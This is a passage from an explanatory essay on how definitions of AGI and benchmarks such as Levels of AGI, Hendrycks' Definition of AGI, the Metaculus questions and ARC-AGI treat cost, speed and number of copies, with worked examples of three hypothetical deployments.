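Results also depend heavily on which work the testers consider valuable. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that choosing tasks by share of GDP is a mistake, because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where very capable models pay off most. Their benchmark covers 11 such fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and intentionally leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% in November 2026. The gap between this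 score and GDPval's 84.9% partly reflects different grading, since GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's. But a developer could cite either test as a measure of economically valuable work. The benchmark's results site, SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, lists the cost per task and each model's score.

### Does economic value require deployment?

Morris and colleagues object that defining AGI by economic value implicitly requires deployment, because a system produces no value until someone uses it. A machine able to do most jobs might do none of them for legal, ethical or social reasons. Under such a definition, a country that banned AI lawyers would delay AGI without changing what any machine could do. Morris and colleagues prefer to define AGI by a system's potential.

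This objection is strongest against actual profits and the third reading, on which machines must get more work done than people, and weaker against the other two. A defender of the charter can answer that "economically valuable" describes the work, not the machine's earnings. Employers already pay people to draft contracts, so drafting contracts is valuable work, and researchers can test whether a model does it better than people do before any law firm buys the model. GDPval is a test of this kind. Morris and colleagues leave room for this answer, since they accept a definition based on the ability to substitute for labour and reject only one that requires the substitution to have happened.

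But whether a system can substitute for labour also depends on its price. Deployment A can do the professional's job, and no law prevents an employer from using it, but an employer with a $600 budget can't replace anyone with a system that costs $60,000 to use. A defender of the definition who wants to keep its economic meaning without requiring deployment could estimate the cost in advance from the price of chips and the number of attempts a task takes. That estimate would still miss some things that deployment reveals, such as how much checking customers insist on. In GDPval's figures, checking cost over a hundred times as much as running GPT-5.

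## Definitions that grade ability against people

Some definitions compare machines with people rather than using markets or prices. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* grades a system by the share of people it outperforms, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Definition of AGI* tests it on the mental abilities that psychologists measure in humans. Neither definition specifies a price, but cost, speed and number of copies can affect the results.

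### The Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues grade systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. A narrow system does one task or a small set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples |
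|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) |

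Level 0 is no AI, and a general system at level 5 is artificial superintelligence. The scheme places the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter at level 4, which was originally called "Virtuoso".

From level 2 upwards, a system is graded against adults who have the relevant skill. On a test of English writing, for example, a Competent system has to match the median of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system has to reach a level's threshold on most cognitive tasks to be graded at that level. Morris and colleagues don't fix the proportion, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

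They also propose six principles for any definition of AGI:

- Judge capabilities, not the processes behind them. A system need not think like a person or be conscious.
- Measure both generality and performance.
- Require cognitive and metacognitive abilities, such as knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
- Judge potential, not deployment.
- Test realistic tasks that people value, even if they are hard to score automatically.
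- Describe a path with several levels, not a single endpoint.

None of the levels or principles sets a price, a time limit or a number of copies. If the system in Deployments A, B and C could do most cognitive tasks as well as the median skilled adult, it would be Competent AGI in all three.

### How the conditions of a test change the grade

Under "potential, not deployment", a single demonstration is enough, so what Morris and colleagues call "non-technical hurdles", such as legal and social concerns, can't delay a verdict. But cost depends on the size of the model, the chips and the number of attempts, which are all technical. A system that needs $60,000 of computing for a $600 job has a technical weakness that doesn't count against it under this principle.

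Some of Morris and colleagues' predictions still depend on cost. They write that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved", and they expect Expert AGI to displace workers as machines become able to substitute for labour in more industries. Deployment A, which does less than half the work of one person, would displace nobody. The predictions make sense if prices fall quickly after the first demonstration, and the grade would then serve as an early warning. Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale because people can deploy the same system with more or less human control. They could have put price and speed on separate scales too.

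"Levels of AGI" allows conditions of use to lower a system's grade. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but adds that the system might be only Competent in practice because most users find it too hard to write good prompts. It concludes that tests should approximate deployed performance rather than idealised performance. If an awkward interface can lower a grade, a 100-hour wait or a $60,000 bill arguably should too. Tests can still judge the potential of an unreleased system, but they should reflect what users would get if it were released.

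The budget can change the grade even when the model stays the same. Suppose each attempt at a task is as good as the work of a skilled adult chosen at random, and someone can reliably pick the best of k attempts. On average, the best attempt ranks at this position among skilled adults:

average rank of the best attempt = k ÷ (k + 1)

With one attempt, the model reaches the 50th percentile and is graded Competent. With nine it reaches the 90th and is graded Expert, and with 99 it reaches the 99th and is graded Exceptional. Real gains would usually be smaller, since a model's attempts aren't fully independent. At Deployment C's price, 99 attempts cost $594, which is less than the professional charges, and they take 12 minutes if run in parallel. At B's price, they cost $59,400. If "potential" means the best result at any budget, the grade may reflect performance that almost nobody can afford.

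Level 5 requires a system to outperform "100% of humans", which compares it with individuals, not organisations. A single copy could beat every engineer at every engineering task and still take far longer to design an airliner than a company with thousands of staff. 10,000 Competent copies, each no better than the median engineer, might design one together, but the levels don't specify whether those copies count as one system. Some definitions of superintelligence, covered in a later section, include speed or numbers directly.

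The chess and Go examples at level 4 include a speed requirement that isn't in the table. In tournament play, a player who runs out of time loses. A machine that needed ten times as long as its opponent, as Deployment A does, would lose on time however good its moves were. Cost had no such limit, so IBM could use a supercomputer for Deep Blue without losing any credit for the win.

### Speed in DeepMind's 2026 framework

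DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and a large sample of people. They would then report a profile of ten scores rather than a single grade, with each score showing the share of people the system outperforms on that faculty.

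Burnell and colleagues also use a different comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This is an easier standard than the skilled adults in Levels of AGI, since a test of medical knowledge would compare the system mostly with people who aren't doctors. People and machines would get the same instructions, response format and tools, but Burnell and colleagues don't say whether both groups would also get the same time or budget.

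Burnell and colleagues discuss speed separately from the ten faculties. A self-driving car has to spot a hazard quickly as well as correctly, and a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. They regard speed as only partly cognitive, because it depends on a system's hardware and network as well as on how it approaches a problem. They conclude that testers should measure speed across all the faculties, but they don't set a minimum. They don't list cost among the further characteristics they want to evaluate, though they recommend separate tests of systems in real deployments, partly to predict economic effects.

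Copies can affect the results too, because Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They note that modern systems may be able to call other AI systems. One that launches a hundred subagents could therefore count as a single test-taker. They acknowledge that this approach makes a model seem to become more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They propose giving the human participants the same tools, which is easy with calculators but much harder with a hundred assistants.

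### Ten abilities, including speed

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes speed in its score for AI systems. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Its tests follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results.

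In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as a score of 100% across ten abilities, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. They gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

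The speed score comes from ten areas worth 1% each:

- searching text or images for a target
- comparing items to find similarities or differences
- reading
- writing
- simple arithmetic
- reacting to a single signal
- reacting to one of several possible signals
- spotting subtle differences
- judging which of two things is larger, brighter or earlier in the alphabet
- moving a pointer

A system earns each point by matching the speed of the average well-educated adult, and any time it spends "thinking" counts against it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 3%, which they earned in reading, writing and arithmetic. GPT-5 was far more capable overall, but it often took a long time in its thinking mode and was slow with images and sound.

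Speed also affects some of the other abilities. Natural conversation, worth 1%, requires a system to reply without long delays. Spatial scanning, also worth 1%, covers speed and accuracy. Another 6% depends on how quickly and easily a system produces ideas and words from memory. Altogether, 18% of the score depends at least partly on speed.

Some of these points depend on how busy the hardware is. People react to a simple signal in about a quarter of a second. In Patil's measurements, the typical wait for a first token was shorter than this when the chip was lightly loaded and far longer when it was busy, so whether a model passes the reaction tests could depend on the time of day.

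A system that fails even one speed test formally falls short of AGI, which requires a score of 100%. It is less clear how much a low speed score should matter. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total score can hide a serious weakness, since a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) develops this concern by comparing ways of combining the scores, on the view that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area.

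A low score reduces a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, more than it reduces an ordinary average. A system with 100% on nine abilities and 30% on speed has an ordinary average of 93% and a geometric mean of 89%. If its speed score falls to zero, the ordinary average is 90% but the geometric mean is zero. Such a severe penalty makes sense for memory, because a system that can't retain anything new may be unable to finish a long project, however much its owner spends. A slow system can still finish, and its owner may be able to buy faster hardware. Speed therefore deserves a milder penalty, except in work such as driving, where a late answer is useless.

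Hendrycks and colleagues leave cost out of their definition of AGI and put it in a separate category, "Replacement AI". Replacement AI does almost all tasks, including physical ones, "more effectively and affordably" than people, making human labour economically obsolete. The researchers separate the two because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

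Deployment A could count as AGI if the system passed all the tests, but it is far too expensive to be Replacement AI. B only matches the professional's price, while C is clearly affordable. To be Replacement AI, C's system would also have to outperform people at almost all tasks, with enough copies to make human labour obsolete. The definition of Replacement AI includes a cost requirement, but the number of copies is only implied by the outcome it requires. Using separate names for AGI and Replacement AI also addresses Grace's complaint about the term "human-level AI".

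Definitions that grade ability against people leave open how to treat the cost of human help. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, notes that definitions of this kind don't state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. If each task needs an expert to write and adjust the prompts, the expert's wages could be a large part of the cost.

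### Quick reactions and quick work

*AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey of ways to test AI, quotes a description of general intelligence as "quickness and quality of response to all cognitive tasks". Psychologists have good reason to include speed. All human brains use the same kind of tissue, so differences in speed on simple problems can indicate something about how well a person's mind works. A machine's speed may only reflect the chips it runs on.

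Speed on simple problems is also different from the time it takes to finish a job:

time for a job = number of steps × time per step + time spent waiting

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly measure the time per step, by testing very short tasks. Burnell and colleagues compare times for the whole job, one minute against six hours. Suppose a system takes 0.1 seconds per step but needs 400,000 steps to prepare a set of accounts. It reacts faster than a person but takes about 11 hours to finish the accounts. Another system that takes two seconds per step and needs only 600 steps fails the reaction tests but finishes the accounts in 20 minutes.

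This is why even a definition that includes speed may not exclude Deployment A. A will fail the speed tests if it takes 100 hours because each step is slow. But if each step is fast and it needs a huge number of them, it could earn all ten points and still take ten times as long as the professional. The time for the whole job is the more useful measure for someone waiting for finished work, while reaction time matters more for driving or conversation.

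### Two formulas for intelligence

Shane Legg, a co-author of both DeepMind schemes, had addressed computing cost much earlier. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be a game, a puzzle or anything else whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The agent, meaning the person or machine under test, takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The total reward in any environment is at most 1. The agent's intelligence is

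Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum covers every environment of this kind. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth. A high score requires good results in most simple environments and reasonable results in many complex ones. Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess.

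The formula measures time in turns rather than seconds. The environment does not change until the agent acts, so an agent that computes for a century before each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves instantly. Learning speed does affect the score, because an agent that needs many turns to discover the rules can miss rewards along the way. But the formula only penalises trial and error in the environment, so an agent can simulate a thousand games between moves without losing reward.

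The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI. Measuring the intelligence of real agents is also difficult because the measure is computable only in the limit, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed a measure that takes account of computing resources. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

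Π_eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(T) × η(Q) × V(π, μ, g, T) ÷ Q

The sum covers environments μ, goals g, periods of time T and amounts of resources Q. The weights ν and γ reflect how much each environment and goal matters, so a tester can favour realistic situations over merely simple ones. τ is 1 if the period suits the goal and 0 if it doesn't. V is the agent's expected reward for pursuing the goal over that period, and η is the probability that the agent uses the amount Q. Goertzel combines time, memory, energy and other resources into the single number Q. If an agent always uses the same amount for a given goal, its score for that goal is the weighted reward divided by that amount.

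Suppose Q, the resource term in Goertzel's ratio, is proportional to cost. Deployments A, B and C produce work of equal quality, so B scores 100 times as high as A, and C scores 10,000 times as high. On Legg and Hutter's measure, all three score the same. Extra copies that do separate tasks don't raise the score on either measure. Doubling the number of copies doubles both the work and the resources, so Goertzel's ratio stays the same.

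Legg and Hutter argue that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already faces them and the definition needn't mention them. If a new kind of computer removed the limits, it would be odd to deny that the immensely powerful machines it made possible were intelligent. They also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a human. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the human just for having a smaller brain. Legg and Hutter consider efficiency an important goal for AI research, but separate from intelligence.

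Goertzel's ratio gives misleading results in cases like the rat. If one system earns 90% of the available reward using 1,000 units of resources, and another earns 9% using 10 units, the weaker system scores ten times as high. Such a ratio can't serve as a threshold for AGI unless the definition also requires a minimum level of performance.

The best argument for counting resources is that intelligence is hard to achieve because resources are limited. AIXItl, a cut-down version of AIXI, searches at each step for the best program up to a certain length and running time by trying every program within those limits. With a maximum length of 1,000 bits, there are more than 10³⁰⁰ programs to try. Given large enough limits, this search would do extremely well on Legg and Hutter's measure, but no real computer could complete even one step. Goertzel suggests that practical AI does something similar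 but replaces the exhaustive search with shortcuts suited to its goals and surroundings, so much of intelligence would consist of finding a good answer without trying everything.

Legg and Hutter come close to this view when they say that solving a problem by trying a vast number of solutions might not require much intelligence. Their formula applies that idea to attempts in the environment but not to computation inside the agent. The computer scientist Pei Wang includes limited resources in his definition of intelligence. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he says that one objection to including them comes from the belief that intelligence means optimisation, under which any shortage of resources is undesirable. Goertzel and Monroe write in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that an intelligence with limited resources will combine general principles with structures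 specialised for its tasks and surroundings.

Goertzel also mentions treating performance, time, memory and energy as separate objectives, which avoids the ratio. Testers could apply this to the Levels of AGI by reporting the grade a system reaches at each budget. In the earlier example of repeated attempts, Deployment C's system would be Competent at $6 a task, Expert at $54 and Exceptional at $594. An employer could then compare each price with the cost of hiring a person of the same ability.

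## Definitions by test

Some definitions of AGI list tests and count any system that passes them all. Forecasting sites favour these definitions because someone eventually has to decide whether the predicted event has happened. The tests can limit speed, the number of attempts or learning time even when the definition doesn't mention them, as two Metaculus questions show. The ARC Prize, a competition based on puzzles that are new to the system, also limits the cost of the answers.

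### The two Metaculus questions

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier standard. A single system has to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat by text and try to tell the program from a person
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone doesn't settle it
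- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The harder question drops the word "weakly". For that one, Metaculus requires a system to:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio, and ask questions designed to expose the machine
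- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a set of exam questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, on the first attempt

Both questions require a "unified" system, one that can explain its own answers or report on its progress, so a developer can't pass by combining four specialised programs. The exam questions cover 57 subjects, and a system must reach a minimum score in each one as well as on average. A system that scored 95% in 56 subjects and 74% in the last would fail, even though its average would be 94.6%.

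### Limits on speed, attempts and practice

Both Turing tests happen live, which sets a minimum speed. The harder question compares the conversation to ordinary text messaging, where people usually answer within a minute or so. A judge who waited five minutes for every reply would soon guess that they were talking to a machine. Replies that came too quickly would also reveal the machine, but a developer can easily add a delay.

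The programming criterion counts only "top-1" accuracy, meaning that the system submits one program per problem, and the program must pass every check. Suppose a system solves 60% of problems on any one attempt, and its attempts fail independently. It would fail the criterion with one attempt per problem, but if a tester could keep the best of three, it would solve about 94% (1 − 0.4³) and pass.

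This rule stops the tester from choosing among programs but doesn't clearly stop the system from doing so. A coding agent can write twenty programs, test them on its own examples, and submit the one that works. The criteria are unclear on whether that counts as one output or twenty. On the ordinary reading it's one, since only one program leaves the system. In that case, the limit on attempts does little to limit spending.

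The harder question allows repeated attempts more openly in its Turing test and model car criteria, where a single successful demonstration is enough. If a robot finishes the car once in fifty tries, its developer can publish the video of that one success. The word "reliably" in the Turing criterion seems to rule out such selection, but according to the next sentences, one well-designed test is enough proof. A single demonstration also needs only one copy of the system.

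The Montezuma's Revenge criterion limits a system to 100 hours of play, or about 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second. Computing between moves doesn't count, so a system could pause the game and compute for a week before each jump. Legg and Hutter's formula also leaves out computing time, because it counts turns instead of seconds. Running copies that share what they learn doesn't get around the limit, since ten copies playing ten hours each would use all 100 hours. But the limit doesn't count any walkthroughs of the game that a language model may have read in training.

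The SAT criterion also limits how much a system can practice, by capping the number of SAT exams in its training data. This was a natural condition in 2020, but developers now train models on much of the public web, which almost certainly includes more than ten SAT exams. A system could therefore easily reach the required score but break this rule.

None of the eight criteria sets a maximum price, although the size of the question sets creates a very loose one. The exam set has about 14,000 test questions, and APPS has about 3,000 interview-level test problems. If a person needs a minute for each question and half an hour for each program, completing both sets would take roughly 1,700 hours. Deployment A costs 100 times as much as the professional and takes ten times as long, so testing it on everything would cost about $10 million and take its single copy almost two years. A large AI company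 could afford this, and could shorten the wait by testing on a sample.

### Deployments A, B and C in conversation

If a person takes 30 seconds to answer each message and the judge takes 30 seconds to write the next one, they complete 120 exchanges in two hours. Deployment A, at a tenth of human speed, takes five minutes to answer each message and completes about 21. It therefore fails this criterion, and with it both Metaculus questions, however good its answers are.

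Deployment A fails because of its speed, not its price. It costs $600 an hour to run, so the whole conversation would cost $1,200. It needs to be ten times faster, and spending more might not help much, because Erdil calculated that delays between chips limit a model's speed at any price.

Deployment B answers at human speed and passes. Deployment C could answer in 0.6 seconds, so it passes if it waits before replying. A fourth deployment with B's speed and A's price of $60,000 per task would also pass, though no employer would pay 100 times a professional's fee for the same work. It would cost $6,000 an hour, or $12,000 for the conversation.

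Deployment A fails if its individual steps are slow. If it is slow only because a long job takes a huge number of quick steps, it might chat at a normal pace and pass.

### Passing the tests without replacing anyone

The fourth deployment illustrates a common objection to the Metaculus criteria, that a system could meet them all and still be too expensive to replace human labour. People who follow the forecast to learn when machines will compete for jobs would then see the question resolve while employers kept hiring as before.

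The tasks are also mostly short. Apart from the model car, nothing requires more than two hours of continuous work, and most of the exam questions take a person a minute or two. A professional's ten-hour job involves keeping track of earlier decisions and catching mistakes before they affect later work. Success on short tasks is weak evidence that a system can do this, and even weaker evidence of what long jobs would cost, because a model that has to reprocess a long history at every step can be cheap for short jobs and expensive for long ones.

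Forecasters may also respond to a question's title instead of its criteria. Someone who reads "general AI system" and imagines a machine that can do any job will give a different date from someone who works through the four items. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the system that eventually resolves the harder question will deserve to be called a general AI system. The market's creator worried that a model unable to develop new capabilities for itself might still qualify. Only seven people traded, and they put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%.

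Machines could also transform the economy long before they pass for human, since a determined judge may still find ways to tell them from people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Such a proof does not help a system meet the Turing or model-car criteria.

Defenders of the criteria can reply that people can judge whether a system meets narrow criteria. Anyone can count rooms in Montezuma's Revenge or check an exam score, whereas 1,900 forecasters would never agree on whether a system was "really" general. This is a good reason to use tests, but not to leave out the price, because testers could check a limit such as "less than $1,000 of computing" as easily as a score.

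The harder question can resolve by a demonstration, by a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could meet the criteria, or by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. A developer's statement would remove the need to run the test, so the live conversation might never take place, and the developer's word would be the only evidence that the system could meet the minimum speed. Brockman's remark that "I do think we're there" wouldn't be enough, since he didn't refer to these criteria, but a more specific statement from OpenAI might be.

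### How the ARC Prize limits spending

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs a series of tests called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need almost no specialist knowledge, and the foundation looks for ones that are easy for people and hard for machines.

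ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". It doesn't specify whether efficiency is measured in money, time or the number of examples a system needs. ARC Prize reports monetary cost most consistently. Its *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task and, according to its notes, shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

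The competition, held on the data-science site Kaggle, is much stricter. Entrants get a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a goal of 85% accuracy "within the Kaggle efficiency limits". *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one entry that ran for twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 chips without internet access. Fixing the chips and running time restricts cost, speed and number of copies together, because an entrant who wants more copies must run each one more slowly or use a smaller model.

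These limits separate the three deployments. In 2024 the foundation paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. If the costs of A, B and C relative to a person are the same as on the ten-hour job, 120 puzzles would cost $60,000 with A, $600 with B and $6 with C. The table assumes that the underlying system can solve all the tasks.

| Test | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, both questions | Fails: replies too slowly | Passes | Passes if it delays its replies |
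| ARC leaderboard, under $10,000 | Too expensive | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| ARC competition, $50 | Too expensive | Too expensive | Within budget |

A budget also handles repeated attempts better than a top-1 rule does. Frieder describes a system in which several independent agents write and test programs for the same puzzle, and another component inspects and revises their answers. Testers would have to decide how many attempts this counts as under the Metaculus rule, but not under a budget, because every attempt uses up some of the same twelve hours.

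### o3 at two budgets

The clearest example of a budget changing a verdict dates from December 2024, when the foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, on ARC-AGI-1. At OpenAI's direction it used two settings, which differed in how many attempts the model made at each task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results for 100 tasks that OpenAI had not seen:

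| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Total cost | $2,680 | $456,000 |

The higher setting used about 172 times as much computing but took only 11 times as long, presumably because many of the attempts ran in parallel. It solved about 12 more tasks out of 100 for an extra $453,000. That is about $38,000 for each additional task, compared with the $5 a person would have charged.

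Whether o3 counted as "human-level" depended on the spending limit. With no limit, it scored 87.5%, above the 85% that the competition's grand prize required. Under the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, only its 75.7% score counted, which was enough for first place but below 85%. Neither setting would have qualified under a limit of $5 a task, the price of paying a person. ARC Prize described o3 as "arguably approaching human-level performance" on these puzzles, but acknowledged that it wasn't yet economical.

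The comparison also depended on which people were chosen. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, gives scores of 97% and 98% for two testers on another private set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Both scores were higher than o3's at every budget the foundation tried.

The costs are estimates, because OpenAI had not published a price for o3 at the time, and the foundation has since revised its figures twice. The figures above assume $80 per million tokens, the price of a later model, o3-pro. At $300 per million, the cheaper run would have cost just over $10,000 and would not have qualified for the leaderboard, even with the same model and the same answers.

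OpenAI never offered customers the o3 preview that had set the record. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, and OpenAI told the foundation that the preview's level of computing wasn't available in it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released version scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium. It scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set introduced a month earlier.

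Time affected the scores too. At high effort, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, because most of the others failed or timed out. It got about 30 right, which is 82% if the missing answers are ignored and 30% if they count as wrong. The foundation left these runs off the leaderboard, partly because the answers that came back first were more often correct, so the 82% was probably too high.

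The price of a high score on ARC-AGI-1 then fell quickly. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had roughly matched the o3 preview's best score for about $12 a task, around 1/390 of the earlier price. Most of the saving came from making fewer parallel attempts. Under a definition with no price limit, success on this test would have come in December 2024. With a limit of $20 a task, it would have come about a year later, and with a limit of $5, later still.

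### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 in late 2026

AI systems have now beaten ARC-AGI-2 as well, under a much tighter budget, though it tests only a narrow skill. At least two members of the public solved each task without training. The best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at 20 cents a task. In the 2026 results, which the foundation released on 4 December, four teams passed 85%, and Faisal reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. These systems cost 42 cents a task or less, under a tenth of what the foundation had paid people for the easier puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

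Much of the effort went into making a capable model run on modest hardware, which would have been unnecessary on a test that ignored cost. Frieder started with an open model of 176 billion parameters, removed some of its specialised parts, and stored most of the rest at three bits per number. Speculative decoding sped up the output. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard.

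ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Efficiency here also means using few actions. ARC Prize found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Counting actions, like the 100-hour limit in Montezuma's Revenge, doesn't limit how much computing a system does between moves.

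Astra scored higher and cost less when it reasoned more. With the foundation's standard software, it scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort, because a model that reasons more before each move finishes the game in fewer moves.

The software around the model mattered even more. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves. An alternative, the "Provider Adapter", also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, and Astra scored 99.9% with it for about $19,000. These figures need some caution because the foundation revised five metrics after the launch, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The gap has persisted in newer models. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% with an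 adapter and 49.8% without one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score in the standard setup, 81.2%.

The foundation seems to have loosened its spending limit. According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it still includes only systems costing less than $10,000, yet the foundation's chart of the leaderboard shows Astra's runs at $19,000 and $26,000. Scores are lower in the competition, where the limits still apply. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. So a system can "solve" ARC-AGI-3 today if its developer is allowed to spend $19,000 and choose the software, but nobody has done so within the competition's limits.

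The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The foundation has never treated passing any one version as proof of AGI. In the o3 announcement, ARC Prize proposed that AGI will have arrived when no one can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That criterion sets no price limit, so a machine that solved every such task for $4,560 would meet it, even though the foundation's own definition of AGI requires human efficiency.

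## Transformative AI as a definition by effect

Definitions of transformative AI describe a change in the world, and any AI that brings it about qualifies, whereas a test such as ARC-AGI measures what a system can do. Most of these definitions set no explicit threshold for cost, speed or number of copies. All three still matter, because a system that is too expensive, too slow or limited to too few copies can't cause a change that large.

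### From Karnofsky to Cotra

The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which wanted a name for the AI developments most worth preparing for. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. He also gave a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways:

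- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that ultimately becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do, unaided, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at "costs in the same range" as employing people.
- It is a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

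Only the description based on jobs includes a cost, and none of the descriptions includes a speed or a number of copies. Karnofsky tied the jobs to 2016, so his description avoids a problem with OpenAI's charter, which is that a task can lose its value once machines can do it cheaply.

The comparison with past revolutions leaves a lot to judgement. By one set of estimates, the world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840 and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Judging by total growth, someone could argue that ordinary software has already helped bring about a comparable transition. Open Philanthropy later acknowledged that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution".

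Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replaced the comparison with a number in her 2020 report on AI forecasting. She defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever doing so was profitable. This definition became the standard one, although she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, that the report's estimates were "very much in flux".

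Cotra chose tenfold because the Industrial Revolution sped up growth by roughly that much. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she put growth at about 0.1% a year before the Industrial Revolution and 1% after. Growth is now 2% to 3%, so another tenfold acceleration would bring it to 20% to 30%.

### What tenfold growth requires

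The time an economy takes to double is

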